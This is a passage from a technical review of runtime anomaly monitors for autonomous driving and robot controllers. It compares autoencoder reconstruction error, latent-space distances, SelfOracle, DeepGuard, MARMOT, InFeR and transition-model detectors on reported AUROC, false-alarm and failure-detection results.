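| 128 | 0.605 | 0.865 |
| 32 | 0.628 | 0.871 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.859 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.708 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.366 |

The best code size was 4 for the X-rays and 32 for the brain scans. According to Cai and colleagues, the code should carry exactly as much information as the normal data contain. An autoencoder with too large a code can also represent anomalies, while one with too small a code rebuilds even normal data badly. They did not offer a way to measure the right amount. *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparison of methods for medical images, calls code size the most effective control but notes that researchers still choose it from test results. A designer can't choose it this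 way without examples of anomalies.

A second explanation is that unfamiliar images contain familiar parts. In *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021) trained one variational autoencoder on images of clothing and another on handwritten digits, then gave both the same images. A variational autoencoder encodes each input as a range of probable codes instead of a single one. The features in the early layers, which represent details such as edges, were strongly correlated between the two models. The correlation was weaker in later layers, which represent more of what the image shows.

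The model trained on clothing images reconstructed digits surprisingly well. Havtorn and colleagues then discarded the detailed codes from its lower layers and regenerated them from the higher layers. The reconstructed digits then looked more like clothing, which suggests that the detailed codes had been responsible for the accurate reconstructions.

Yoon and colleagues found that autoencoders can also recombine larger parts. They trained an autoencoder on nine of the ten digits and tested whether its error separated the tenth from the rest. The average AUROC was 0.677. For the digit 1 it was 0.131, so the autoencoder usually rebuilt the unfamiliar 1s with lower error than the familiar digits. They suggest that it assembled the missing digit from parts of others, since a 4 laid over a 7 looks rather like a 9. A similar monitor on a car might accept a street with an impossible layout if its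 kerbs, walls and road markings were ordinary.

Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, offers a third explanation, which is that inputs with smaller numbers tend to give smaller errors, even if the relative error is the same. In the speed example, dividing the readings (1, 1.4) by ten gives (0.1, 0.14), and the error falls from 0.04 to 0.0004. In the extreme case, an autoencoder with no added constants rebuilds an image of zeros perfectly.

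Reconstruction error can be low on an unfamiliar image when the autoencoder rebuilds features from a classifier, as Zhou's does. Classifiers tend to respond more weakly to unfamiliar images, so the feature values are small and the error is small too. Zhou therefore uses a normalised distance between the features and their reconstruction.

Plain images can also have low reconstruction error. Yoon and colleagues trained an autoencoder on small colour photographs and tested it on uniform grey images. The AUROC was 0.006, so the grey images almost always had lower errors than the photographs. They explain that simple images are easy for the decoder to produce, whatever their brightness. A covered lens or thick fog can make a camera image nearly uniform, so a monitor with this fault might be least likely to raise an alarm in those conditions.

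These explanations can all hold at once. Each describes a way that an autoencoder can rebuild inputs well even when they are outside the normal set. The linear proof requires only that some well-rebuilt inputs lie far from the data. It applies even if the autoencoder cannot copy every input and the unfamiliar input is neither small nor plain.

### Adding a distance in latent space

In the speed example, the code for (100, 100) is 100, while all the training codes lie between 0 and 2. A monitor that also checks the code would notice the difference. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) adds such a check. For a code $z$, the *Mahalanobis distance* is

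$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the training codes and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which describes how widely they spread and how their components vary together. With a one-number code, $D$ is simply the number of standard deviations from the mean. If the training speeds are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the code 100 is about 171 standard deviations from the mean, while the code 1.2 for the readings (1, 1.4) is only 0.35 away.

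The combined score is

$$s(x) = \frac{D(z)}{\sigma_D} + \frac{e(x)}{\sigma_e},$$

where $e(x)$ is the reconstruction error, and $\sigma_D$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of the two quantities on held-out normal data. Dividing by them stops one quantity from swamping the other.

In the paper's tests, each autoencoder trained on one digit and had to distinguish it from the other nine. For each digit, the table below uses the code size at which plain reconstruction error worked best.

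| Normal digit | Numbers in the code | AUROC, error alone | AUROC, combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.861 | 0.912 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.778 | 0.836 |
| 9 | 8 | 0.916 | 0.946 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.920 | 0.802 |

The combined score did better for eight of the ten digits, slightly worse for 1 and much worse for 5. With a code of 32 numbers, however, it raised the AUROC for 5 from 0.807 to 0.944. The remedy therefore still depends on choosing a suitable code size.

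The tests also used only one digit as normal data, which avoided the harder case where training codes form several clusters. If the codes form two clusters around 0 and 10, their mean is 5. An anomaly whose code is 5 then has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, even though no training code is near it. Measuring the distance to each cluster separately would detect this anomaly, but not one whose code falls inside a cluster. Bouman and Heskes conclude from their own experiments that distance or density in latent space doesn't always reveal an anomaly.

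### Rebuilding from stored examples

Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, change what the decoder receives. Their autoencoder has a memory of typical normal codes, which it learns during training. It processes each input in four steps:

1. The encoder computes a code.
2. The memory module compares this code with every stored item and gives similar items more weight.
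3. It sets very small weights to zero and rescales the rest to add up to one.
4. The decoder rebuilds the input from the weighted mixture of stored items.

For example, an autoencoder trained only on 5s turned a 9 into a similarly shaped 5, which produced a large error. The third step is needed because a mixture of many stored items can come close to an abnormal code.

The average AUROC rose modestly, from 0.962 to 0.975 when one digit counted as normal, and from 0.917 to 0.941 on surveillance video of a walkway, where vehicles and bicycles counted as anomalies. Cai and colleagues later compared the method with a plain autoencoder of the same code size on medical images. The method's AUROC was higher on chest X-rays (0.696 versus 0.675) but lower on one collection of brain scans (0.639 versus 0.826).

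Yoon and colleagues point out that a memory can also make the autoencoder worse at rebuilding normal inputs that differ from the stored ones. For a robot, that would mean more false alarms in ordinary situations that were rare in the training data.

### Making the error high elsewhere

The *normalised autoencoder* of Yoon and colleagues addresses the gap in training directly. It treats the reconstruction error $e(x)$ as a measure of how improbable an input is:

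$$p(x) = \frac{\exp(-e(x)/T)}{\Omega}.$$

Here $T$ controls how quickly the probability falls as the error rises, and $\Omega$, the total of the numerator over all possible inputs, makes the probabilities add up to one. Training maximises the probability of the normal data by lowering their error or by raising the error of other inputs, which reduces $\Omega$.

Suppose there are only three possible inputs and $T$ is 1. The first is normal and has an error of 0, the second is abnormal but also has an error of 0, and the third is abnormal with an error of 3. The numerators are 1, 1 and 0.05, so the normal input has a probability of about 0.49. Raising the second input's error to 3 increases this probability to 0.91. Ordinary training would not raise the second input's error, since the normal input's error is already zero.

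With real images, nobody can add up the numerator over every possible input. The training procedure instead searches for images that the autoencoder currently reconstructs well, then adjusts the weights to raise the error on those images and lower it on normal ones. The search starts in latent space because the images the decoder can produce are the most likely to have low errors.

This made a large difference in tests on small images:

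| Normal images | Unfamiliar images | AUROC, plain autoencoder | AUROC, normalised autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine of the ten digits | The remaining digit (average) | 0.677 | 0.955 |
| Colour photographs | House numbers | 0.175 | 0.920 |
| Colour photographs | Uniform grey | 0.006 | 0.963 |

The search makes training slow, although scoring a new image takes no longer than with a plain autoencoder. The method is also sensitive to its settings. In tests with 9 as the unfamiliar digit, it did worse than a plain autoencoder when the code had 2, 4 or 8 numbers, and better when it had 16 or more. Removing the requirement that all codes lie on the surface of a sphere lowered the AUROC from 0.957 to 0.662. All these tests used still images, so they don't show how well the method would predict a controller's failures.

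### Searching for blind spots before deployment

Whichever autoencoder a designer chooses, Bouman and Heskes recommend at least checking it for anomalies that it rebuilds well. The check needs no collection of abnormal examples, because the decoder can generate candidates. For a monitor with a small code, it could go as follows:

1. Lay a grid over the latent space that extends beyond the training codes.
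2. Decode each grid point into an input.
3. Pass this input through the autoencoder and compute its error.
4. Pick out the inputs whose error is below the alarm threshold, especially those whose codes lie far from the training codes or between clusters.
5. Inspect them to decide which are anomalies and which are merely unusual normal inputs.

A grid becomes impractical as the code grows. With 20 values for each number, a two-number code needs 400 points, but a 32-number code needs about $4 \times 10^{41}$. For larger codes, Bouman and Heskes suggest *projected gradient descent*. This method starts from some code and repeatedly changes it in the direction that reduces the error, moving it back into a permitted region whenever it leaves. The designer could define that region to exclude codes close to the training data, so that the search doesn't return normal inputs.

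An anomaly found by the search proves that the monitor has a blind spot, but the monitor may still have blind spots if the search finds none. The search covers only inputs that the decoder can produce, and gradient descent can miss some of those. Different inputs can also share a code, so a real input may have a very different error from the decoded input with the same code. In the speed example, (1, 1.4) and (1.2, 1.2) have the same code, but only the first has a positive error.

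Someone also has to judge whether each suspicious input could occur in operation and whether the controller would fail on it. A nearly uniform image has a counterpart on a road, but a strange mixture of two digits may not. The regions with low reconstruction error can change with the random seed or after a single epoch, so the designer has to repeat the search on the final weights after any retraining.

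## How well does image reconstruction error predict a controller's failures?

In simulated bad weather, image reconstruction error has predicted roughly three quarters of a car's crashes, with two or more false alarms for every correct alarm. It has done worse on real robots. Its predictions are unreliable partly because an autoencoder can reconstruct unfamiliar images well, and partly because the error is averaged over the whole image, while the controller's safety can depend on a small part of it.

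### Every pixel counts equally

Mean squared error weights every pixel equally, but a steering network mainly needs the edges of the road and anything standing on it, which may fill very little of the image.

Take an image 66 pixels high and 200 wide, with pixel values between 0 and 1. It has 13,200 pixels. Suppose an obstacle of 10 by 10 pixels stands in the lane, and the autoencoder paints plain road in its place, with an error of 0.5 at each pixel. The obstacle adds

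$$\frac{100 \times 0.5^2}{13{,}200} \approx 0.0019$$

to the mean squared error. Now suppose that there is no obstacle, but a cloud makes the whole scene darker by 0.1 and the autoencoder returns the usual brightness. The cloud adds

$$\frac{13{,}200 \times 0.1^2}{13{,}200} = 0.01,$$

which is more than five times as much. If the rest of the image is the same, any threshold low enough to catch the obstacle also flags the cloud. The obstacle would have to grow to about 23 by 23 pixels to add as much as the cloud does, and by then the car may be too close to stop.

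Designers can train the autoencoder to rebuild brightened and darkened images. This reduces the cloud's effect on the reconstruction error but doesn't increase the obstacle's. ThirdEye, a monitor described in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, instead uses *attention maps*, which estimate how much each part of an image influences the driving network. It scores the maps by averaging them or by reconstructing them with an autoencoder. The score depends on the network as well as the image, but is only a proxy for the network's uncertainty.

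### The SelfOracle experiment

The 2019 test of SelfOracle in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* is the usual reference point for reconstruction error on camera images, and later studies still use SelfOracle as a baseline. Its developers collected 124,638 images in a driving simulator by driving ten laps of each of three tracks (Lake, Jungle and Mountain), in both directions and in clear daylight. They then trained three steering networks, Epoch, Chauffeur and NVIDIA's DAVE-2, which could all drive several laps in normal conditions without leaving the road.

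The team added darkness, rain, snow and fog to the simulator. Each network drove two laps of each track under eight conditions:

- normal daylight, as in training;
- a day/night cycle, rain, snow or fog alone;
- the day/night cycle combined with rain, snow or fog.

The 72 simulations covered every combination of three networks, three tracks and eight conditions. The weather varied between its lightest and heaviest over 60 seconds, so that a car met the same bend in both light and heavy rain. The simulator recorded a failure whenever the car hit something or left the road, then returned the car to a safe position.

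Several autoencoders learned to reconstruct the training images. The simplest had one hidden layer, and others were deeper, convolutional (built from small filters that slide across the image) or variational. A recurrent network also learned to predict each frame from the previous ones, and its prediction error was used as the score.

**The threshold.** The team chose a target for false alarms in normal driving, then set the threshold to match it. If each pixel's error follows a bell curve, the mean of the squared errors approximately follows a *gamma distribution*, a skewed curve over the positive numbers:

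$$f(e) = \frac{\beta^{\alpha}}{\Gamma(\alpha)}\, e^{\alpha-1} \exp(-\beta e).$$

Here $e$ is the reconstruction error, $\alpha$ sets the shape of the curve, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\Gamma$ is a function that extends factorials to all positive numbers. The team picked the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that made the errors on normal images most probable. For a target $\varepsilon$, the threshold is the error that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the fitted curve exceeds:

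$$\theta = F^{-1}(1-\varepsilon),$$

where $F(e)$ is the share of the curve below $e$.

For the variational autoencoder on the DAVE-2 data, the fit gave $\alpha = 15$ and $\beta = 392$. The mean error is then $\alpha/\beta$, or 0.038, with a standard deviation of 0.010. A 5% target gives a threshold of about 0.056, and a 1% target gives about 0.065.

By these numbers, a small obstacle adds little to the reconstruction error. If the same fit held for the 66 by 200 image, the obstacle would raise a typical error from 0.038 to 0.040, far below either threshold. To raise the error to 0.056, the obstacle would have to cover about 30 by 30 pixels, nearly half the height of the image.

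SelfOracle also averages the error over recent frames so that one odd frame does not raise an alarm, but this slows its response to sudden hazards. If it averages over ten frames, an obstacle that appeared three frames ago has only three tenths of its full effect on the averaged error.

**The windows.** The team scored the monitor on recorded images, cut into windows of 30 frames, or about three seconds. An alarm had to leave time for a response, so the last 50 frames before each failure, more than four seconds, did not count. Suppose the car crashes at frame 1,000:

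| Frames | Label | Effect of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 890–919 | Safe window | False alarm |
| 920–949 | Failure window | Hit |
| 950–999 | Reaction period | Ignored, because it comes too late |
| 1,001–1,060 | Recovery after the restart | Ignored |

If the monitor raises no alarm in frames 920–949, the crash counts as a miss. An alarm at frame 900 counts as false even though the crash comes about nine seconds later. Some of the recorded false alarms may therefore be early warnings.

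### What SelfOracle caught and missed

With the variational autoencoder and a target false positive rate of 5%, the monitor caught 149 of the DAVE-2 network's 196 failures (76%). It raised false alarms in 304 of the 2,274 safe windows under changed conditions, a false positive rate of 13.4%. Its precision was 33%. In normal conditions, its false positive rate was 4.2%.

The other two networks gave similar results:

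| Steering network | Failures caught | False positive rate, changed conditions | Precision | False positive rate, normal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 149 of 196 (76%) | 13.4% | 33% | 4.2% |
| Epoch | 158 of 209 (76%) | 14.5% | 32% | 4.9% |
| Chauffeur | 98 of 121 (81%) | 9.6% | 20% | 4.9% |
| All three | 405 of 526 (77%) | 11.9% | 28% | 4.6% |

Chauffeur coped best with the weather, yet precision was lowest for it, since the autoencoder's score takes no account of which network is driving.

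For comparison, the team rebuilt DeepRoad, an earlier method that measures the distance between an image's features and those of training images. DeepRoad detected 33% of the failures across the three networks, with a false positive rate of 9.7%.

The results depended heavily on the choice of autoencoder. For DAVE-2 at the same 5% target, the convolutional autoencoder caught only 6 of 196 failures. It also raised alarms less often in the changed conditions than in normal ones, possibly because plain images, such as those of fog or darkness, are easy to reconstruct.

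The recurrent network caught only 16 of 193 failures, but it ranked the windows about as well as the variational autoencoder did (AUROC 0.903 against 0.902). Its misses therefore came mainly from a threshold that was too high. The convolutional autoencoder's AUROC of 0.821 suggests that its threshold also caused some of its misses.

### Why the headline looks better

With a target false alarm rate of 5%, SelfOracle's variational autoencoder caught 77% of failures and had a false positive rate of 4.6% in normal driving. With a 1% target, the false positive rate fell to 0.2%, but the monitor caught only 56% of failures. The SelfOracle paper's summary reports 77% of failures predicted with a 1% false alarm rate in normal driving, a combination that doesn't appear in its detailed results.

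The larger gap is between normal and changed conditions. The gamma fit controls false alarms only on images like those used for the fit. Light rain raises the reconstruction error across the whole image, whether or not it makes the steering network fail. The team expected this, noting that the altered tracks differ greatly from the training tracks even where the weather is too mild to cause a failure.

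Even 13.4% may understate how much safe driving the alarms would have interrupted. When one false alarm directly followed another, the team counted only the first, because the car would already have switched to its fallback. This count measures how often the fallback would start, but not how long it would last, which would also matter to a passenger. The convolutional autoencoder raised no alarms at the stricter target, so its record of 4,282 safe windows for DAVE-2 should be complete. The variational autoencoder's record at the 5% target has only 2,274. If the missing 2,008 were all repeated alarms, the variational autoencoder was in alarm for 54% of the safe windows.

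### DeepGuard and graded responses

SelfOracle's developers did not connect the alarm to the car's controls. Hussain, Ali and Hong (2021), in *DeepGuard*, did so in the same simulator, with the same three network designs and the same way of setting the threshold. Their system responds more strongly as the reconstruction error rises:

1. From 0.05 to 0.059, it first waits to see whether the error falls again, then warns the driver that the car may leave its lane.
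2. From 0.059 to 0.069, it also slows the car.
3. Above 0.069, where the team observed most collisions, it can apply the emergency brake and hand control to the driver.

For DAVE-2, the variational autoencoder predicted 184 of 220 failures (84%), with a false positive rate of 14.7%. The responses prevented 88% of the predicted failures, which implies that the system prevented about 74% of all failures. The monitor also raised 309 false alarms, each of which could trigger a response.

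Hussain and colleagues conclude that DeepGuard outperforms SelfOracle, but they compare SelfOracle's published counts with results from new simulations that used newly trained networks. The rise from SelfOracle's 76% to DeepGuard's 84% may come partly from an easier test. DeepGuard's precision was 37%, so false alarms still outnumbered correct ones. Like SelfOracle's developers, the team attributes the false alarms to mild weather, which raises the reconstruction error without endangering the car.

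A graded response to reconstruction error assumes that a larger pixel error means greater danger. This is reasonable for fog, which raises the error as it hides the road, but it fails for a small obstacle, which leaves the error in its typical range, too low to trigger even the first level of response.

### What simulated weather can and cannot show

SelfOracle's developers collected 765 labelled failures in simulation, where crashes hurt no one. The public driving recordings they considered contained none. Simulation also let them repeat a drive with one condition changed and test several monitors on the same failures. Their results are good evidence that reconstruction error rises in weather that makes the driving networks they tested fail.

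These results are weaker evidence that the error predicts a particular crash. The monitor did almost as well six seconds before a failure as it did closer to the failure, and the team warns that this may be an effect of the tracks. Because the weather worsened gradually, the images were already unusual long before the car left the road. A simple heavy-rain detector might have predicted many of the same failures.

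The setup also suits a score that averages over pixels, because weather and darkness alter most of the image. The cars drove on the tracks where they had trained, so the experiment did not test unfamiliar roads. It also did not test a small obstacle in otherwise clear conditions.

The rates don't apply to ordinary driving either. The team changed the conditions in seven of every eight simulations, so failures were far more common than they would be on real roads, which made precision higher.

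Simulated images may also differ from camera images in ways that matter to an autoencoder. Hussain and colleagues defend their use of a simulator by citing an earlier finding that simulated and real data lead to similar predictions. This finding supports testing steering networks in simulation, but an autoencoder has to reproduce fine texture and sensor noise that need not affect a steering network's output.

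### A different ranking on a physical rover

In *MARMOT*, Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023) tested SelfOracle's autoencoders on a small rover that follows a road marked with coloured tape. Its steering network drove 30 laps of each of two indoor circuits without a failure. The team then caused failures by applying filters such as blur or fog to the camera image, changing the surroundings by covering a line or adding an obstacle, or replacing the steering network with a badly trained one.

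The ranking of the autoencoders reversed on recordings of DAVE-2 in the simulator used for SelfOracle. In simulated bad weather, the variational autoencoder caught 100% of the failures and the convolutional one caught 18%. On the rover, with filtered images, the variational autoencoder caught 9% on the first circuit and 10% on the second, while the convolutional one caught 17% and 27%.

Ayerdi and colleagues suggest that the convolutional autoencoder may be more sensitive to anomalies in real images. They also note that the simulated disturbances looked subtler and lasted for the whole drive, while the rover's were stronger and began abruptly. The experiment can't separate these explanations. A designer therefore can't safely use simulator results to choose an autoencoder for a robot.

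The perfect score in simulation is also less impressive than it looks, because the monitor only had to detect bad weather. The weather was present from the start of each drive, and an alarm at any point in the stretch before a failure counted as a hit. The monitor still raised alarms in 17% of the tests in normal conditions, even though those images came from its own training data.

On the rover, the team also recorded milder disturbances that the steering network could handle. These runs test whether a monitor can tell harmful changes from harmless ones. The table compares the convolutional autoencoder, which performed best of the four on the rover, with a test that uses the controller itself.

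| Disturbance | Circuit | Autoencoder: failing runs flagged | Autoencoder: harmless runs flagged | Mirror test: failing runs flagged | Mirror test: harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image filter | 1 | 17% | 8% | 35% | 50% |
| Image filter | 2 | 27% | 6% | 65% | 8% |
| Changed surroundings | 1 | 18% | 16% | 44% | 22% |
| Changed surroundings | 2 | 11% | 20% | 56% | 44% |
| Badly trained network | 1 | 12% | 1% | 100% | 53% |
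| Badly trained network | 2 | 9% | 16% | 100% | 23% |

When the surroundings changed, the autoencoder flagged failing and harmless runs about equally often. It may have detected some of the changes, but its alarms were almost useless for predicting whether the rover would leave the road. Each circuit had only nine failing and nine harmless runs of this kind, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

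An autoencoder that uses only images also cannot detect failures caused by a badly trained network before the rover starts to go off course. The surroundings are normal, so until then the images resemble those the autoencoder was trained on.

The mirror test is part of MarMot, the monitor that Ayerdi and colleagues propose. It flips the camera image from left to right and runs the steering network on the flipped image, which should produce the opposite command. If the first command is 0.20 to the right and the second is 0.05 to the left instead of 0.20, the score is the difference, 0.15. The test caught every failure of the badly trained networks, but it also flagged many harmless runs. On the first circuit, it flagged filtered images more often when they were harmless than when they led to a failure.

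The team set each threshold on the rover 10% above the highest score in seven normal laps, which helps explain why the autoencoders missed so many failures. But the autoencoders also ranked runs poorly. When the team compared failing runs in changed surroundings with normal laps, the convolutional autoencoder's AUROC was 0.38 on the first circuit and 0.32 on the second, both worse than chance. Recording length may explain part of this. On the first circuit, a normal lap averaged 363 images and a failing run in changed surroundings averaged 138, so the normal lap had more chances to produce one high score.

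The monitors also had little time to raise an alarm, because the rover left the road about seven seconds after the image filter began on the first circuit and about five seconds after it began on the second. All the monitors did much worse when they had to raise the alarm one or two seconds before the failure.

### Blocked paths and busy textures

A blocked path can be dangerous even if it looks simple. In *InFeR*, Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025) studied robots that follow paths using cameras. They recorded 180 ten-second test runs, half of them in offices and gardens that were new to the robot. Eight seconds into 90 of the runs, the cameras went black, the path was blocked, or an obstacle suddenly appeared close by.

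Reconstruction methods were poor at detecting blocked paths that had few visual features, because a closed door or blank wall can fill the view and still be easy to reconstruct. They also raised false alarms on fine texture, which is hard to reconstruct but often harmless. Both errors occur because the methods measure how hard an image is to reconstruct, not whether the robot can drive through what it shows.

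Wang and colleagues then kept the same variational autoencoder and changed only the score. This autoencoder gives each number in an image's code a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$. Training keeps these close to a standard bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The new score, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how far an image's codes depart from that curve:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2\right).$$

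For a code of one number with $\sigma = 1$, the score is 0 when the mean is 0 and 4.5 when the mean is 3. The score doesn't depend directly on how well the decoder reproduces the floor's texture.

This score detected failures better than pixel error did, even though both used the same autoencoder weights. Some of pixel error's mistakes therefore come from how it scores an image, so changing the score can help without retraining the autoencoder. The team suggests that the short codes contain less irrelevant detail than the rebuilt images. The new score could still respond to the wrong part of an image. In one example, floor textures influenced it most, although the actual problem was a closed door.

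Instead of using a separate autoencoder, InFeR retrains the controller so that the controller's internal code keeps the information needed to choose an action and discards much of the rest. It then applies the same divergence to that code. The better of its two versions clearly outperformed the reconstruction methods, and it highlighted the door. In trials on a real robot, with 20 for each type of failure, it detected all the camera failures and blocked paths, and 90% of the sudden obstacles. Every trial included a deliberately caused failure, so the trials measure missed detections better than false alarms.

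### Features, outputs and labelled failures

Two recent comparisons of driving monitors score features instead of pixels. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) argue that autoencoders trained on limited data usually fail to capture enough of what distinguishes one scene from another. They instead use *vision foundation models*, networks trained on very large and varied image collections. Such a model turns each image into a list of features, and a second model estimates how probable those features would be in the training data.

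Across 12 collections of real and synthetic images, this approach detected new objects and changed conditions better than existing methods. In another test, a network that labels the parts of a street scene became more accurate as more of the most unfamiliar images were discarded beforehand. This shows that the score is related to perception errors, but the images came from fixed collections, not from a controller running in a closed loop.

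Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, asked how much such features add to what a system's outputs already reveal. Their first task used a network that draws a map of nearby lanes from camera images. A frame counted as a failure if the drawn lanes were on average more than 0.5 metres from the real ones. They compared monitors on 4,439 frames:

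| What the monitor uses | Trained on labelled failures? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity of the network's internal features | No | 0.636–0.729 |
| The same kinds of internal features | Yes | 0.753–0.780 |
| The lanes that the network drew | Yes | 0.825 |

Unfamiliarity was a useful signal, but a monitor trained to predict errors from the same internal features did better. A monitor given only the finished map did better still. It could use signs such as low confidence, uneven lane widths and duplicate lanes, none of which measures how unfamiliar the scene is.

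The second task used a network that plans a car's path. A monitor trained on 512 numbers from inside the planner reached an AUROC of 0.868 at predicting large path errors. Another monitor used 24 numbers describing the car's current state, the driving command and the planned path, and reached 0.924. This comparison is partly circular, because the planned path helps determine the path error. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated it with failures such as touching the road boundary or coming too close to other road users, whose labels depend on information that the 24 numbers leave out. Adding the numbers from inside the planner to those 24 still brought no statistically clear improvement.

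The tests used recorded drives, so they don't show whether an alarm would have prevented a crash. They did not include pixel reconstruction error, but they do set a standard for judging it. A designer who has labelled failures should check that adding an image-based monitor predicts them better than using only the car's speed, command and planned path, which are all easy to record.

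## Do monitors that predict the next state make fewer errors?

In simulation, monitors that predict the next state usually separate faulty from normal operation better than autoencoders do. They can detect faults in which each observation looks normal on its own, but they detect some of these only a little better than chance, and their alarms can come very late. Most of the evidence comes from artificial faults that don't necessarily endanger anything, so it is a weaker guide to how many alarms would be correct.

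### Faults that no single observation reveals

For example, a cart might travel at up to 2 metres a second and gain 0.10 metres a second from each push of its motor, until a worn bearing reduces the gain to 0.04. A push might then raise its speed from 1.00 to 1.04. Both speeds are common in the training data, so a monitor that scores each speed separately misses the fault. A monitor that also receives the action can predict a speed of 1.10 and measure the shortfall of 0.06.

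A delayed sensor is harder to detect. Its readings are old but genuine, so each one looks normal on its own. They look wrong only when something changes, such as when the controller brakes and the reported speed keeps rising. While the cart travels at a steady speed, a reading from ten steps ago equals the current one, so no monitor can detect the delay.

The advantage comes as much from the extra input as from prediction. An autoencoder that reconstructed the state, action and next state together could in principle also learn that a push adds 0.10.

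### How a transition monitor works

A transition monitor works like an autoencoder-based one, except that its normal data are transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state. During operation, its transition model predicts the next state, and the monitor compares this prediction with the actual next state once it is observed. It raises an alarm if the difference, often averaged over recent steps, exceeds a threshold.

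Some of these monitors, including those in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) and *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), set the threshold by conformal prediction, which uses held-out normal data to limit false alarms.

Later studies often use the *probabilistic ensemble dynamics model* (PEDM) as a baseline. It trains several networks, each of which predicts a bell curve of possible next states instead of a single one. The monitor draws samples $\hat{s}^{(i)}_{t+1}$ from all the curves and scores the real next state $s_{t+1}$ by its distance from the closest sample:

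$$z_t = \min_i \big\| s_{t+1} - \hat{s}^{(i)}_{t+1} \big\|^2.$$

If the samples for the cart are 1.09, 1.10 and 1.12, a real speed of 1.11 scores 0.0001 and the faulty speed of 1.04 scores 0.0025. Scoring against the closest sample makes the monitor tolerant of natural variation in motion. If the wheels sometimes slip in normal runs, some samples should include a slip.

A large prediction error may mean a fault or just a transition that is hard to predict, as Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) point out in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. For instance, a spacecraft's speed changes abruptly when its leg touches the ground, and a tiny error in the predicted height can put the predicted contact one step too early or too late. A threshold low enough to catch a subtle fault in flight might then cause a false alarm at every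 landing.

A large prediction error also doesn't show that the controller is failing. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) explicitly states the usual assumption that the controller should be uncertain where the transition model errs, because both learned from the same data. This is plausible, but two networks can generalise differently from the same data. After touchdown, for example, the controller may need only to keep the engine off, even if the model predicts the bounce badly.

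In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) tested early monitors that predicted each observation from previous ones. On seven simulated machines, their average AUROC was 0.92 to 0.96 for sensor faults but only 0.77 to 0.83 for changes in the physics, such as wind, gravity or engine power. The monitors raised alarms on roughly 10% of normal time steps, which Danesh and Fern consider far too many for practical use. Predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead helped detect slow sensor drift but delayed every alarm by about as many steps.

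### Nine faults on a lunar lander

*OOD-RL-Bench* compares eight detectors on a simulated spacecraft that can fire its left, right or main engine, or none, as it lands. Its state consists of eight numbers for position, speed, tilt, rate of turning and whether each leg touches the ground. The team fitted every detector to 30 normal runs of up to 500 steps, then tested it on 20 runs for each of nine faults, all of which began at step 166.

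PEDM had the highest mean AUROC, 0.874. A detector that used statistics of recent time steps, such as their average and variation, came second with 0.839, and the autoencoder scored 0.705. With a threshold that caught 95% of the faulty time steps, PEDM would also have flagged 38% of the normal ones, and the autoencoder would have flagged 67%.

The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each fault and the average number of steps it took to raise an alarm at its own threshold. A run without an alarm counts as 334 steps.

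| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Steps to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the readings | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings drop to zero at random | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Some readings shuffled in time | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| All readings shift suddenly | Density | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Readings arrive late | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |
| Engine command sticks | Density | 0.919 | 45.3 |
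| Every movement becomes larger | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Movements become larger only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 |
| Movements grow gradually larger | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 |

A transition model should have its clearest advantage on late readings and the main-engine fault. PEDM ranked best on both, but its scores were not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. It also detected a large fault better than a small one. Its AUROC was 0.608 when every movement became 15% larger and 0.927 when the increase was 120%.

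The density detector scores each state on its own, yet it beat PEDM at detecting the stuck engine command. Repeating the wrong command soon pushed the spacecraft into unusual states, which a monitor can detect without a model of how the engines work.

Simple statistics also did well on corrupted readings, which is consistent with results for *DEEDEE*, a detector from Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025). It uses only an episode's average and the episode's similarity to a summary of the training data, yet it matched or beat more elaborate detectors on standard tests with about one six-hundredth of the computation. Aljaafari and colleagues suggest that many kinds of anomaly leave simple statistical traces, so a high average score on such tests may not require a good model of the machine.

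Although PEDM ranked well, its main error at the thresholds used was raising the alarm late or not at all. Its threshold was the highest score in held-out normal runs. Scores in faulty runs often stayed below it until late in the run, even when they were higher than normal scores from the same moment. With larger movements, window statistics had a slightly lower AUROC than PEDM (0.899) but raised the alarm after 27 steps, compared with 297 for PEDM.

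### Scores that rise without a fault

The AUROCs in the table come from *matched-time evaluation*, which compares each score in a disturbed run with the score at the same time step of an undisturbed run with the same random seed. Many earlier studies instead compared scores before and after the fault within one run.

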